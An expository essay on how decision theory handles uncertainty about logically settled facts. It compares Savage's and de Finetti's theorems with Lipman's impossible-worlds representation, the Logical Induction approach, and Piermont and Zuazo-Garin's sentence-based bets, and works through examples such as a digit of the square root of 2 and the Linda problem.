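# Representation theorems and inexploitability as standards for agents uncertain about logic

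## Uncertainty about facts that logic already settles

Decision theory studies how agents choose, or ought to choose, under uncertainty, and its textbook cases mostly concern events in the world, such as tomorrow's weather. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a statement whose truth already follows from things the agent knows. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) illustrates the difference with a computer whose program we know but whose output we don't. Perhaps the input depends on a coin toss we did not see. Or perhaps the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, and we have not worked that out. We could settle the question about the digit by thinking, whereas we would have to look at the coin.

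Two lines of research try to describe an agent that is uncertain about facts logic already settles. Economists place conditions on the agent's preferences and prove that an agent meeting them acts as if it held certain beliefs. Logicians and computer scientists treat the agent's beliefs as prices and ask whether anyone could make unlimited money by trading at those prices.

In *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience* (1999), the economist Barton Lipman imagines an agent who must choose between $100 and a box. A blackboard says that the box is empty if the 10,000th digit of the square root of 2 is 1, and contains $200 otherwise. The agent knows what a square root is, and Lipman adds that he could also be given mathematics textbooks. The agent therefore has all the relevant information, but hardly anyone in his place would know what is in the box.

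A sensible person might give 1 a probability of 10%, since there are ten possible digits and no evident grounds for favouring any of them. The box is then worth 0.9 × $200 = $180 on average, and anyone not very averse to risk takes it. Garrabrant and colleagues likewise hold that a good reasoner should put about 10% on "the *n*th digit of π is a 7" when *n* is large and no efficient way of guessing the digits exists. The same 10% can be used to calculate the value of working out the digit first. Someone who did so would take the $100 if the digit was 1 and the box if not, for an average of 0.9 × $200 + 0.1 × $100 = $190. Working it out is therefore worth $10, and a person who faced weeks of long arithmetic would do better to take the box without doing it.

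Standard theory does not allow for uncertainty about logical facts. Leonard Savage, the statistician who gave the theory its usual form, recognized the problem. In a passage that the philosopher Ian Hacking discussed, Savage considered a person who must risk money on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, that person would have to compute the digit, even if doing so cost more than the prize. Savage wondered whether one could improve the theory by allowing for the cost of thinking or whether the attempt would end in paradox, "as I am inclined to believe but am unable to demonstrate".

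### States, acts and preferences

In Savage's 1954 framework, a state is a complete description of one way the world might be, and exactly one state is true. A consequence is whatever the agent ends up with, such as a sum of money. An act is an option, which Savage models as a function from states to consequences. For example, a $1 bet on rain assigns $1 to every state in which it rains and $0 to all the others. The agent's preferences rank all such functions.

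Savage then laid down axioms for the ranking. It must cover any two acts and be transitive, so an agent who prefers *f* to *g* and *g* to *h* also prefers *f* to *h*. Under another axiom, the sure-thing principle, the preference between two acts depends only on the states where their consequences differ. If two bets pay the same amount whenever it stays dry, for example, only their payoffs in the rain matter. From these and a few more technical conditions, Savage proved that there is a probability *P* over the states and a utility function *u* over the consequences such that the agent prefers *f* to *g* exactly when the average of *u*(*f*(*s*)) over the states *s*, weighted by *P*, exceeds the same average for *g*. *P* is unique, and *u* is unique except for the choice of a zero and a unit, as with a temperature scale.

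A representation theorem shows that behaviour satisfies certain axioms if and only if some objective, such as a probability, a utility function or both, rationalises it (Isaiah Andrews, *Revealed Rationality*, 2026). Naive versions of decision theory start from probabilities and utilities and derive the choices, as *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* points out, whereas the standard theory starts from preferences and constructs both numbers from them. The agent need not have any numbers in mind, so long as it chooses as if it did. An economist can infer these numbers from the choices, which is what the phrase "revealed preference" refers to. For example, if someone values every dollar alike and would swap a gamble between $200 and nothing for $180 in cash but for no less, she is acting on a probability of 10% that she will get nothing.

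This backward step fails for Lipman's box because, on the usual interpretation, a state must be a consistent description as well as a complete one. Suppose the agent knows the axioms of set theory and the rules of inference, in the sense that they hold in every state. A state in which they held but some theorem failed would contradict itself, so there is no such state. Every theorem therefore holds in every state and has probability 1, whether or not anybody has ever proved it. The agent is logically omniscient, meaning that it knows every logical consequence of what it knows.

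Lipman assumes for the sake of discussion that the 10,000th digit is not 1. Then no consistent state leaves the box empty, so the acts "take the box" and "accept $200 in cash" both assign $200 to every state. Acts that assign the same values to every state are the same function, so Savage's model contains only one offer here. If the digit were 1, the box would be a sure $0. In either case, an agent cannot value the box at $180 or value working out the digit at $10. The model also cannot represent a person who responds differently to two logically equivalent statements. In the model, reading the blackboard and reading "this box holds $200" give an agent the same information.

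The same conclusion follows without mentioning states. By the laws of probability, if *A* implies *B*, then *B* is at least as probable as *A*. Garrabrant and colleagues let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, and suppose that it is true. Then φ is provable, and since any statement implies a provable one, 1 + 1 = 2 implies φ. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2. To keep the 10% probability, a theorist has to give up part of the standard apparatus. In Savage's framework, the candidate is the requirement that states be logically consistent. Dropping it admits the inconsistent states that philosophers call impossible worlds.

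### Prices that lose for certain

Betting offers another way to arrive at probabilities. Frank Ramsey mentioned it in passing in the 1920s, and Bruno de Finetti worked it out in 1937. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes the standard bet, in which an agent pays *q* dollars for a ticket worth $1 if some claim is true and nothing if it is false. The price *q* represents her degree of belief in the claim, assuming she is equally willing to buy or sell the ticket for that amount.

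Suppose she prices a ticket on *A*, "it will rain in Boston tomorrow", at $0.60 and a ticket on not-*A* at $0.50. A bookie sells her both for $1.10. Exactly one ticket pays $1, so she loses 10 cents whether or not it rains, although each price looked fair to her. If the two prices had added up to $0.90, the bookie would have bought both tickets from her, and she would again have lost 10 cents. A Dutch book is a set of bets like this, each acceptable at the agent's own prices, that together lose her money whatever happens.

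De Finetti's theorem covers any finite number of events *E*₁, …, *E*ₙ, with the agent's price *p*(*E*ᵢ) for each. The bookie chooses stakes *b*₁, …, *b*ₙ, positive where he buys tickets from her and negative where he sells them. His profit in a state ω is the sum of

*b*ᵢ × (1 − *p*(*E*ᵢ)) over the events that hold in ω, and of *b*ᵢ × (0 − *p*(*E*ᵢ)) over those that do not.

A Dutch book exists if, for some choice of stakes, bets at the agent's prices lose the agent money in every state. De Finetti proved that none exists if and only if some probability function, defined on the events being bet on and all their logical combinations, agrees with the agent's prices.

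The first half of the proof shows that the bookie has no sure profit if a probability *P* agrees with the prices. His average profit over the states, weighted by *P*, is the sum of *b*ᵢ × (*P*(*E*ᵢ) − *p*(*E*ᵢ)), which is zero, so his profit cannot be positive in every state. The second half uses geometry to find a sure profit when no probability agrees with the prices. Each state becomes a point whose coordinates are 1 for the events that hold in it and 0 for the others. The price lists that a probability can produce are exactly the weighted averages of those points. In the rain example the points are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their weighted averages form the line segment between them, where the two prices add up to 1. The agent's prices, (0.60, 0.50), lie off that segment. A flat boundary separates any point outside such a set of averages from the set, and the direction at right angles to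 the boundary gives the bookie's stakes. Here the direction is (−1, −1), which means selling one ticket of each kind.

The theorem is both a result about exploitation and a representation theorem. Its first condition concerns what an opponent could do to the agent, its second describes the agent as having a probability, and de Finetti showed that the two are equivalent. Andrews presents the theorem as the simplest member of the family that includes Savage's theorem, and proposes the size of the sure loss as a score for language models. The theorem does not single out one probability as correct. Prices of 0.60 on rain and 0.40 on no rain satisfy its conditions, and so do prices of 0.01 and 0.99.

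### A bookie who knows one more theorem

Suppose the agent prices ten tickets at 10 cents each, one for each possible value of the 10,000th digit of the square root of 2. The prices add up to $1, so a bookie who knows only that exactly one of the ten values is correct cannot guarantee a profit. A bookie who has computed the digit and knows it is not 1 can sell her the ticket on 1 for 10 cents and never pay out. He can make more from Lipman's box. If she owns it and values it at $180, he can buy it for $181, open it and take out $200.

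Someone who has seen a coin land heads can win money for certain from someone who has not. This is not a Dutch book, because there is a consistent state in which the coin landed tails and the same bet would have lost. But logic settles the digit, so there is no consistent state in which the bookie loses the bet on it. The classical definition therefore counts the agent as incoherent if she doesn't know the digit, but not if she doesn't know how the coin landed.

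The philosopher Ellery Eells, in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence* (1990), spelled out what the Dutch book argument assumes about the agent's opponent. The opponent need not know more than the agent about matters of fact. He needs only enough logic and mathematics to detect the incoherence in her prices, and simple techniques will then find bets that exploit it. Similarly, the bookie in *Dutch books coherence and logical consistency* sees a spreadsheet of the agent's degrees of belief and knows nothing else about the world. Garrabrant and colleagues conclude from Eells's discussion that a bookie who knows one logical fact the agent lacks can make a Dutch book against her, so only a logically omniscient agent is safe from all Dutch books.

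As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article shows, how much logic a "sure" loss involves depends partly on how the axioms are worded. If they require probability 1 only for the truths of propositional logic, an agent can satisfy them all and still be certain to lose by betting against "if *b* has *F*, then something has *F*". If they require it for all logical truths, no mechanical procedure can meet the requirement, because none can decide in general whether a sentence is a logical truth.

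The strict standard also gives the agent an awkward incentive to guess. Suppose she must post a price on the claim that the 10,000th digit is even. A price of one half fits her evidence, but an opponent who knows the answer will take 50 cents from her whether the digit is even or odd. If she posts 1 or 0 at random, she has an even chance of losing nothing, and only such a guess has any chance of being coherent. The encyclopedia's article uses a case like this, which goes back to Ralph Kennedy and Charles Chihara, to question whether degrees of belief and betting prices are the same thing. One may also doubt that sure losses matter if there is no clever bookie or the agent can decline to bet. This objection counts more against the claim that incoherence costs people money than against the use of Dutch books as a test, since the test concerns the prices themselves and not whether anyone will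 exploit them.

An obvious repair, which Hacking proposed in 1967, is to require that the bookie know no more than the agent does, about logic as well as about the world. Eells objected that this asks far too little. If the agent has not noticed that her prices clash, a bookie with only her knowledge has not noticed either, so she counts as rational. She could price rain at 0.60 and no rain at 0.50, as long as she never compared the two. Daniel Garber had suggested in 1983 that agents should be omniscient about one limited part of logic, for example the truths that follow from the meanings of "and", "or" and "not" alone. Eells found this too strict, because it requires certainty about tautologies too long for anyone to recognise, and too lax, because it lets an agent doubt "for all *x*, if *x* is *F* then *x* is *F*", which contains a quantifier. He thought that whether an agent must recognise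 a logical fact should depend on the fact's complexity, but he did not supply a measure of complexity.

De Finetti proved that an agent's prices fit a probability distribution exactly when no bookie can make a sure profit from them, but this equivalence fails without logical omniscience. His proof uses the same list of states to define the probability and to check that the bookie profits in every state. Suppose an agent is unsure of a digit that the bookie knows, and she charges 10 cents for a $1 bet on each of the ten possibilities. Her list has ten states, and her prices fit a uniform probability over them. The bookie's list has only the true state, so he is certain to profit by buying the bet on the correct digit. Whether a probability accounts for the agent's behavior and whether anyone can profit from it without risk are therefore questions with different answers, and a theorist can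 study either one without the other.

Lipman takes the representation approach, deriving the agent's list of states, including inconsistent ones, from her choices. Garrabrant and colleagues work on inexploitability and, much as Eells had wanted, use computational complexity to limit what they require of the agent. They require prices from which no trading strategy that a computer can generate in polynomial time can earn unlimited profits while risking a limited sum. Polynomial time here means a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the day's number. A bookie who has looked up a single digit can win only a limited amount from such prices before they reflect the digit too.

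## Deriving beliefs from preferences with impossible worlds

Lipman gives three reasons against the obvious way to represent an agent who is unsure of a digit, which is to keep Savage's theory and add inconsistent states to its list.

One problem with adding impossible worlds to Savage's framework is the number of comparisons it requires. Savage's agent ranks all possible acts, and each new state multiplies the number of acts. Suppose she can bet on any of the first 10,000 digits of the square root of 2 and thinks each could have any value. Lipman counts at least 100,000 states, where logic allows only one. An act is then a list of at least 100,000 sums of money, one for each state, instead of a single sum. He finds it odd to study the limits of someone's reasoning by assuming that she can make vastly more comparisons than she would need to if she knew the digits.

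He also asks what would justify the particular states that the theorist adds. Suppose the box holds 200*x* dollars, with *x* = 1, and the agent understands multiplication but misses that this makes $200. The model then needs a state in which 200 times 1 is not 200. A dry state on a rainy day is also false, but we can describe coherent circumstances in which it is dry. Nobody can do this for a state where multiplication works as usual and 200 times 1 is something else.

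Lipman thinks the most important objection may be the one about conditional preferences. Savage's axioms require, roughly, that the agent have well-behaved preferences conditional on any event. If the states include inconsistent ones, she must have sensible preferences even after learning that envelope *a* holds $10 more than *b*, *b* holds $10 more than *c*, and *c* holds $10 more than *a*.

He therefore leaves the states and acts unchanged and derives the impossible worlds from the agent's preferences, as Savage derives probabilities and utilities. Her behaviour determines which worlds the theorist must add. Her acts remain functions on consistent states, and she never has to rank anything under the assumption that a contradiction is true.

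### Information sets and recognised equivalence

Lipman starts from a set of sentences, which can be formulas or statements in English, and the theorist specifies which sets of these sentences count as consistent. Every subset of a consistent set must also be consistent. A state is a consistent set that would become inconsistent if any other sentence were added. The sentences in a state are true there, and all others are not true. Lipman assumes that there are finitely many states and that the sentences in any consistent set are all true together in at least one state. Acts assign a sum of money to each state.

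Savage's theory begins with one preference relation and derives from it how the agent chooses after learning something. Lipman instead takes as given a separate preference relation for every information set, which is any consistent set of sentences the agent might be told, including the empty set for being told nothing. Each relation ranks the acts as the agent would after hearing that information and thinking about it in her own way. The theorist must know all these rankings, though the agent need not be able to predict them. Lipman concedes that it may be hard to observe enough of them for a conclusive test.

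Lipman needs so many impossible worlds because ordinary expected utility treats information as ruling out states, so it cannot distinguish logically equivalent information sets. He attributes the problem to this treatment of information, not to averaging utilities across states or updating by Bayes' rule, and he keeps both of those.

His example language has three sentences: *p*, not-*p*, and "*p* or not-*p*". A set of these sentences counts as consistent if it does not contain both *p* and not-*p*. Six sets are consistent, and two of them are states: {*p*, *p* or not-*p*} and {not-*p*, *p* or not-*p*}.

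Let *p* be "it will rain tomorrow", and call the two states wet and dry. The agent is choosing what to sell at a market stall. Umbrellas earn $30 if it is wet and nothing if it is dry, while ice cream earns $20 if it is dry and nothing if it is wet. Let *x* be what an act earns in the wet state and *y* what it earns in the dry state. When nobody has mentioned the weather, she ranks acts by *x* + 2*y*, so she prefers ice cream, which scores 40 to the umbrellas' 30. If someone then remarks that it will either rain or not, she ranks acts by *x* + *y* and prefers umbrellas, 30 to 20. If she is told that it will rain, she looks only at *x*, and if she is told that it will not, only at *y*. In both of those cases, also hearing that it will either rain or not doesn't change her ranking.

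The remark is a tautology, but such remarks affect people. In *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) survey attempts to model possibilities an agent has not thought of. They treat it as the distinguishing sign of such an agent that a statement like "event *x* might or might not happen" can change her decision. No probability over the wet and dry states yields both of the stallholder's rankings, since the tautology rules out neither state.

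Lipman calls two information sets recognised equivalent, written *I* ≈ *I*′, if they are true in the same states and the agent has the same ranking of acts after learning either one. The stallholder recognises {*p*} as equivalent to {*p*, *p* or not-*p*}, and {not-*p*} as equivalent to {not-*p*, *p* or not-*p*}. She does not recognise the empty set as equivalent to {*p* or not-*p*}.

He uses this relation to order sets of propositions by how informative they are to her. *I* is at least as informative as *I*′, written *I* ⊒ *I*′, if *I* ≈ *I*′ or if *I* is recognised equivalent to *I* and *I*′ taken together. In the second case, adding *I*′ to *I* does not change her rankings. So {*p*} ⊒ {*p* or not-*p*}, because once she expects rain, the remark that it will rain or it won't adds nothing. But the remark is more informative to her than being told nothing.

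Her preferences are consistent if the ordering is transitive and *I* ⊒ *I*′ holds exactly when *I* is at least as informative as each individual sentence in *I*′. This is a technical sense of "consistent", separate from the consistency of sentences.

### Theorems 1 to 3

An extended state set, *S*⁺, contains all the consistent states and possibly some impossible worlds, which are other sets of sentences that may be contradictory or incomplete. Let *S*⁺(*I*) be the worlds in *S*⁺ where everything in *I* is true. The extended set preserves the equivalences the agent recognises if *I* ≈ *I*′ exactly when *S*⁺(*I*) = *S*⁺(*I*′). So if she reacts differently to two logically equivalent pieces of information, *S*⁺ must contain a world where one is true and the other is not.

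By Theorem 1, *S*⁺ preserves recognised equivalence if and only if, for all information sets *I* and *I*′, *I* ⊒ *I*′ exactly when *S*⁺(*I*) is contained in *S*⁺(*I*′). Under this condition, more informative information sets leave fewer worlds open. By Theorem 2, an extended state set that preserves recognised equivalence exists if and only if the agent's preferences are consistent.

With three sentences, there are only eight worlds to check for the stallholder. Two are the consistent states. Because the remark changes her ranking, some world must lack "*p* or not-*p*". That world cannot contain *p*. If it did, being told *p* would leave it open but being told *p* together with the remark would rule it out, and she treats those two cases alike. For the same reason, it cannot contain not-*p*. That leaves only the empty set, a blank world in which none of the three sentences is true. Adding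 it to the two consistent states is enough to account for her preferences. When she is told nothing, all three worlds are open. The remark rules out the blank one, and news of rain leaves only the wet state.

Theorem 3 turns this into a theory of choice, which Lipman calls extended expected utility. The representation consists of an extended state set that preserves recognised equivalence, a utility function, a probability over all the worlds, and an extension rule that assigns every act a payoff in the impossible worlds without changing its payoffs in the consistent states. After learning *I*, the agent prefers the act with the higher average utility over *S*⁺(*I*), with the probabilities rescaled to add up to 1. The consistent states compatible with *I* must have some positive probability, unless *I* makes her indifferent among all acts. Without this condition, a theorist could represent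 nearly any behaviour by putting all the probability on impossible worlds.

If the stallholder gives the wet, dry and blank worlds a probability of one third each, and every act pays the same in the blank world as in the dry one, then before the remark she values umbrellas at (30 + 0 + 0)/3 = $10 and ice cream at (0 + 20 + 20)/3, or about $13.33. The remark eliminates the blank world, so she then values umbrellas at $15 and ice cream at $10. The blank world can be read as how someone pictures tomorrow when the question of rain has not occurred to them.

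An agent with such a representation must have consistent preferences, and each of her rankings must be representable, meaning that some numerical function reproduces it. Lipman also assumes that she has only finitely many distinct rankings. The converse holds if either of two further conditions is met. The first is that the language is broad, meaning that it contains at least one contradiction. The second is that her preferences satisfy weak state independence, meaning that whenever information, in her view, pins down the state, she ranks acts by the utility of their outcomes in that state. She must use the same utility function throughout, and it must take every real value. Some agents who satisfy neither condition still have a representation.

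Under weak state independence, Lipman's proof gives equal probability to a suitable list of worlds. It then goes through them from those where the most is true to those where the least is, choosing each impossible world's payoffs so that the total over the worlds open after *I* equals the number that represents the agent's ranking after *I*. For the stallholder, the list has four worlds, including one where only "*p* or not-*p*" is true. After the remark, the wet and dry states already contribute *x* + *y*, so this remark-only world has payoff zero. With nothing said, the total has to be *x* + 2*y*, so the blank world has payoff *y*. Each new ranking brings a new world whose payoffs can be chosen freely, so the proof can match a ranking of any shape and never uses the sure-thing principle.

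Lipman considers the requirement of a broad language quite innocuous, though less economic in character than the alternative. But it admits some strange agents. Suppose the stallholder's language includes the sentence "it will rain and it will not". The theorist can then make a copy of the wet state that differs only in containing this contradiction. No information set contains a contradiction, so nothing she could be told separates the copy from the original, and the theorist can choose the copy's payoffs freely too. Suppose also that on being told it will rain she chooses ice cream, because she then ranks acts by what they earn in dry weather. If an act earns *x* in wet weather and *y* in dry weather, let it pay *y* − *x* in the copy. Given rain, its total is *x* + (*y* − *x*) = *y*, so she counts as maximising expected utility while choosing the stall that will certainly earn nothing.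 With a broad language, Theorem 3 therefore constrains how the agent's rankings at different information sets fit together but hardly constrains any single ranking. Weak state independence rules out the stallholder's case.

### How far the preferences fix the worlds and probabilities

The probability in Savage's theorem is unique, and *A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents* (Elliott 2017) includes a uniqueness clause in its general statement of representation theorems. Lipman's theorem has no such clause.

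The state set is not unique. Of the eight candidate worlds for the stallholder, the wet, dry and blank ones are compulsory. Three are excluded because they contain *p* or not-*p* without the disjunction. The other two, the remark-only world and the world where all three sentences are true, are optional. Adding either or both changes none of the equivalences she recognises, so four different state sets fit her. Lipman characterises the acceptable state sets in general and shows that simple assumptions about the agent's reasoning narrow them. For example, if an agent recognises every implication from one single sentence to another, all her worlds are unions of intersections of consistent states. The stallholder recognises these implications, and the five worlds available to her are exactly the ones this rule generates.

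The probabilities are even less constrained, because the payoffs in impossible worlds can be adjusted to offset changes in them. All three representations below reproduce every ranking the stallholder has.

| Probability of wet (pays *x*) | Probability of dry (pays *y*) | Remark-only world | Blank world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | none | 1/3, pays *y* |
| 9/20 | 9/20 | none | 1/10, pays 4.5*y* |
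| 2/5 | 1/5 | 1/5, pays *y* | 1/5, pays 2*y* |

In the second row, the total before the remark is 9/20 × (*x* + *y* + *y*), which ranks acts by *x* + 2*y* as before. In the third row, it is 2/5 × (*x* + 2*y*) before the remark and 2/5 × (*x* + *y*) after it. So before the remark, her probability of rain is 1/3, 9/20 or 2/5, depending on the row, and her probability that it will either rain or not is 2/3, 9/10 or 4/5. Adjusting the blank world's payoffs can make this second probability any number strictly between 0 and 1. If the theorist uses only the wet, dry and blank worlds, wet and dry must be equally probable, because only those two remain after the remark, when she ranks acts by *x* + *y*. The third row shows that they need not be equally probable once an optional world is added.

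Lipman acknowledges that his extension rule is unrestricted and suggests looking for natural restrictions on it. One might require that no act pay more in an impossible world than its best payoff in the possible worlds, or less than its worst. With the three compulsory worlds, this rules out the second row and requires the blank world's probability to be at least one third, but it sets no upper limit below 1. This plausible restriction therefore narrows down the stallholder's beliefs but doesn't determine them.

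Dekel and colleagues explain why this matters, using an earlier theory by the economist David Kreps in which an agent ranks menus from which she will later choose. Suppose she cares only about how many of the items *c*, *d* and *e* a menu contains. One representation gives her three subjective states, with a different item worth 1 in each and the others worth nothing. Another has three states in which *c*, *d* and *e* are worth 2, 0 and 1, then 1, 2 and 0, then 0, 1 and 2. A menu's value is the sum, over the states, of the value of its best item. Menus of one, two and three items are therefore worth 1, 2 and 3 in the first representation, and 3, 5 and 6 in the second. Both rank the menus the same way, and so does a representation that pools all six states. A larger state space therefore doesn't mean that an agent is more worried about the unforeseen, since the same agent can be represented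 with three states or six. Similarly, the number of impossible worlds in the stallholder's representation does not measure how confused she is.

In *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini extend Kreps's setting and obtain uniqueness results that he could not. According to the survey, they do this by letting the menus contain lotteries as well as definite items. Even then, Kreps's model does not give meaningful subjective probabilities when preferences depend on the state, and the free payoffs in Lipman's impossible worlds create much the same difficulty.

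An impossible world reveals a logical lapse only if it separates two equivalent pieces of information, as the blank world does. Lipman applies his theorem to agents who recognise every logical equivalence, and finds that adding worlds can represent them by expected utility even when they violate the sure-thing principle. This extends a result by Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, who showed that one class of nonadditive probabilities is equivalent to ordinary expected utility on an enlarged state set. If the stallholder is logically perfect and so ignores the remark, the blank world disappears, but the incomplete remark-only world may remain.

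### Reasoners whom consistency excludes

Lipman finds transitivity of the ordering fairly natural but points out that it rules out an important kind of agent. Suppose an agent can deduce only *I*′ from *I*, but can deduce *I*″ from *I*′. If she is told only *I*, she may run out of time before she reaches *I*″. We would then expect *I* ⊒ *I*′ and *I*′ ⊒ *I*″, but not *I* ⊒ *I*″. No extended state set can represent this, because the ordering corresponds to containment between sets of worlds, and containment is transitive.

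Whether a time-limited agent breaks the axiom depends on a detail that this sketch leaves open. By the formal definition, *I* ⊒ *I*′ usually requires her to rank acts the same way whether she hears *I* alone or *I* and *I*′ together. Suppose she has one hour, and needs an hour to get from some axioms to a lemma and another hour to get from the lemma to a theorem. If she hears only the axioms, she can prove the lemma but not the theorem. If she also hears the lemma, she can use the hour to prove the theorem. When the theorem bears on her choice, she ranks acts differently in the two cases, so the axioms do not count as at least as informative as the lemma, and the chain that would have violated transitivity never forms. Her preferences can then be consistent, but the state set is inaccurate because it includes a world where the axioms hold and the lemma fails, which she ruled out when she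 proved the lemma.

The violation occurs when a hint saves her no time. For example, she might work through what she is told in order and spend the hour deriving the lemma from the axioms, even though she was given it. Then her rankings are the same whether she is given the axioms alone or the axioms with the lemma. The lemma alone still leads her to the theorem, but the axioms alone do not. So the theory excludes some resource-bounded reasoners and misdescribes others. This is a serious restriction for a theory of bounded rationality, because lack of time is among the most common reasons people don't know what their knowledge implies.

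The other half of consistency rules out a case that Lipman calls quite plausible. Someone told *I* may find that also hearing φ changes nothing, and that also hearing ψ changes nothing, but that hearing both makes her see a connection and change her mind. A state set cannot represent this, because the worlds where φ and ψ are both true are exactly the worlds shared by the φ worlds and the ψ worlds. If φ is true in every *I* world and so is ψ, then both are true in every *I* world, and hearing both changes nothing.

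Lipman sketches how the theory might include the burden of computation. The agent's information about the world stays fixed while the set of acts she can choose from varies. When more is at stake, she should think harder, and her subjective state set should become finer. One could then infer how burdensome thinking is for her from how her state set changes with the available acts. This is a proposal for further work, and Theorem 3 does not include it.

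### The agent's procedure

Lipman's representation of an agent's choices is not meant to describe what goes on in her head. This is his reply to a common complaint about models of limited reasoning, that they give the agent a harder problem than the one she could not solve. Someone who cannot compute a digit would have to list impossible worlds, assign them probabilities and average over them. To decide rationally how much to compute, she would also have to decide how to decide, and so on without end. Lipman writes that it makes no sense to ask "how can the agent carry out this complex task?" when the task is only the theorist's description of whatever she manages to do.

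The reply answers the complaint, and it applies equally to Savage, whose agents need no numbers in mind. But if the stallholder's blank world only summarises her rankings, the theorist cannot infer from it that she failed to think of rain. Dekel and colleagues defend "as if" models by arguing that they can predict behaviour correctly without being literally true. In Lipman's theory, though, the rankings of all acts at all information sets are inputs, and the theorist then chooses the payoffs in impossible worlds to fit them. The theory adds only the restriction that consistency places on how the rankings fit together.

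Cozic (2005), in *Impossible states at work*, argues that impossible worlds are the best available device for modelling choice without logical omniscience. He compares them with awareness structures, in which an agent believes a sentence only if it is true in every state she considers possible and is on a list of sentences she is aware of. A choice rule such as "maximise the worst outcome" is applied to the states she considers possible. Shortening her list doesn't change those states, so her logical limitations don't affect her choices unless the rule is rewritten to take sentences into account. With impossible worlds, her limitations are represented by extra states in the set, so they can affect her choices under the ordinary rule.

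He claims only that impossible worlds provide a framework for expressing realistic states of mind, not a theory of which states of mind people have. The framework also still idealises the agent, since she never errs in finding the act that satisfies the choice rule, however muddled her worlds are. Lipman can dismiss this problem because he never said that she applies the rule. Cozic hopes for more realistic cognitive states, so he cannot dismiss it and leaves it as an open question.

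Elliott also takes credences to be more than a summary of choices. He means the graded beliefs of everyday psychology, and he thinks preferences help to characterise them but do not fully determine them, since evidence and reasoning matter too. He proves a theorem for people who may be deductively fallible, hold incoherent credences and maximise expected utility only for a limited class of gambles. Its axioms apply to only some of their preferences, whereas Lipman's conditions apply to all of them. The uniqueness of the credences matters a great deal on Elliott's approach, because if a person's preferences fit a credence of one-third in rain as well as a credence of nine-twentieths, we cannot tell from them how likely the person thinks rain is.

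### Acts that logic merges

Lipman avoided the explosion in the number of acts by keeping them as functions on consistent states. This limits how well the theory handles his opening example. The box and $200 in cash are still the same act, so the extension rule must give them the same payoffs in every impossible world. The theory can therefore represent someone who prefers $100 to the box at first and changes her mind on learning the digit, but not someone who would rather have $200 in cash than the box, as practically anyone would.

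Piermont and Zuazo-Garin (2020), in *Failures of Contingent Thinking*, identify this use of objective states as the main difference between Lipman's method and theirs. They add that he deals with whether agents recognize equivalences and leaves out more general failures, such as missing an implication. This criticism is a little too strong, because his ordering does track which implications an agent sees, although he can only define it through equivalences.

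Lipman suggests a solution in his conclusion, which is that an act could be a function from sentences to consequences, much as a contract attaches payments to written clauses. A perfectly rational reader would translate the clauses into states, but a less rational one might not. In his example, a contract fully insures an agent in every consistent state. She may still regard it as risky, because its payments vary across the worlds she considers possible, and she may prefer a simpler contract that in fact covers less.

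## Preferences over bets described in words

Two later theories start from sentences, much as Lipman suggested, and don't use his consistent states. The theorist observes how the agent ranks options described in a given collection of sentences, then derives the states from that ranking, as Savage's theory derives probabilities. In these theories, Lipman's box and $200 in cash are different options, because a description of the box mentions a digit and a description of the cash does not.

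### Adding a sentence to a bet

In the January 2026 version of their paper, Piermont and Zuazo-Garin start with any collection of sentences in ordinary language. A bet is a payoff and a list of one or more sentences, and it pays if at least one sentence on the list is true. These bets depend on wording, so the agent may value bets on two logically equivalent sentences differently. The only data are her preferences among the bets. Payoffs are in units of utility, but they can be in dollars if the agent values every dollar equally.

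Suppose she holds a bet that pays $1 if the streets are wet. Someone offers to let it pay also if it is raining. If she thinks the streets are wet whenever it rains, the extra way of winning is worth nothing to her. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin turn this into a definition. An agent perceives that a list Φ implies a list Ψ if, for every payoff *x* and every further list Γ, she is indifferent between

a bet of *x* on Ψ and Γ together, and a bet of *x* on Φ, Ψ and Γ together.

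The further list is included because a single indifference could be an accident. If she would pay to add Φ to even one list containing Ψ, she must think that Φ can be true when Ψ is false, so she does not think that Φ implies Ψ. To confirm that she does think so, an experimenter would have to try every list, and ten sentences make 1,023 lists.

By this definition, someone perceives that Φ implies Ψ if she believes that Φ never holds without Ψ, whatever the source of that belief. Someone certain that Linda is not an astronaut will pay nothing to add "Linda is an astronaut" to any bet, so she perceives that this sentence implies "Linda is a dentist" and every other sentence. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin call a sentence like "Linda is an astronaut" null for her. Similarly, anyone certain that it is raining perceives that every sentence implies rain. So perceived implication alone does not distinguish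 a grasp of logic from confidence about the facts.

### Three explanations of one pair of prices

The Linda in these examples comes from an experiment that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983. They described her as 31, single, outspoken and very bright, a former philosophy student who cared deeply about discrimination. Eighty-five per cent of subjects thought she was more likely to be a feminist than a feminist bank teller, and more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller.

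An agent might value a $1 ticket on "Linda is a bank teller and a feminist" at 30 cents and one on "Linda is a bank teller" at 10 cents. At these prices, a bookie can sell her the first ticket and buy the second from her, gaining 20 cents up front. If he has to pay her $1 on the first ticket, she also has to pay him $1 on the second. We can tell from the two prices that she made a mistake, but not what it was.

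She may hear "Linda is a bank teller", next to the longer sentence, as "Linda is a bank teller and not a feminist". People often fill in unspoken qualifications like this. The two sentences then exclude each other for her, so a single bet that pays if either is true is worth 30 + 10 = 40 cents. Or she may take "and" to mean "either", as in "he invited friends and colleagues". The longer sentence is then true whenever Linda is a bank teller, so including "bank teller" in the bet adds no value and the combined bet is worth 30 cents. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin propose the combined bet as a way to tell these two agents apart.

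They present both readings as consistent with the experiment, but the "either" reading explains only half of the ranking. On that reading, the conjunction is true whenever Linda is a feminist, so it should be at least as likely as "Linda is a feminist", but most subjects ranked it lower.

In a 2021 version of the paper, Piermont and Zuazo-Garin also describe the possibility that the agent understands "and" perfectly but breaks the laws of probability by giving the conjunction a larger likelihood than the wider event that contains it. The theorist there observes only how likely the agent finds each single sentence, and for a large class of behaviour cannot tell faulty logic from faulty probabilities. The combined bet could distinguish them here. If the agent understands the logic, she knows that the combined bet wins exactly when Linda is a bank teller, so she values it at 10 cents, 20 cents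 less than the conjunction by itself.

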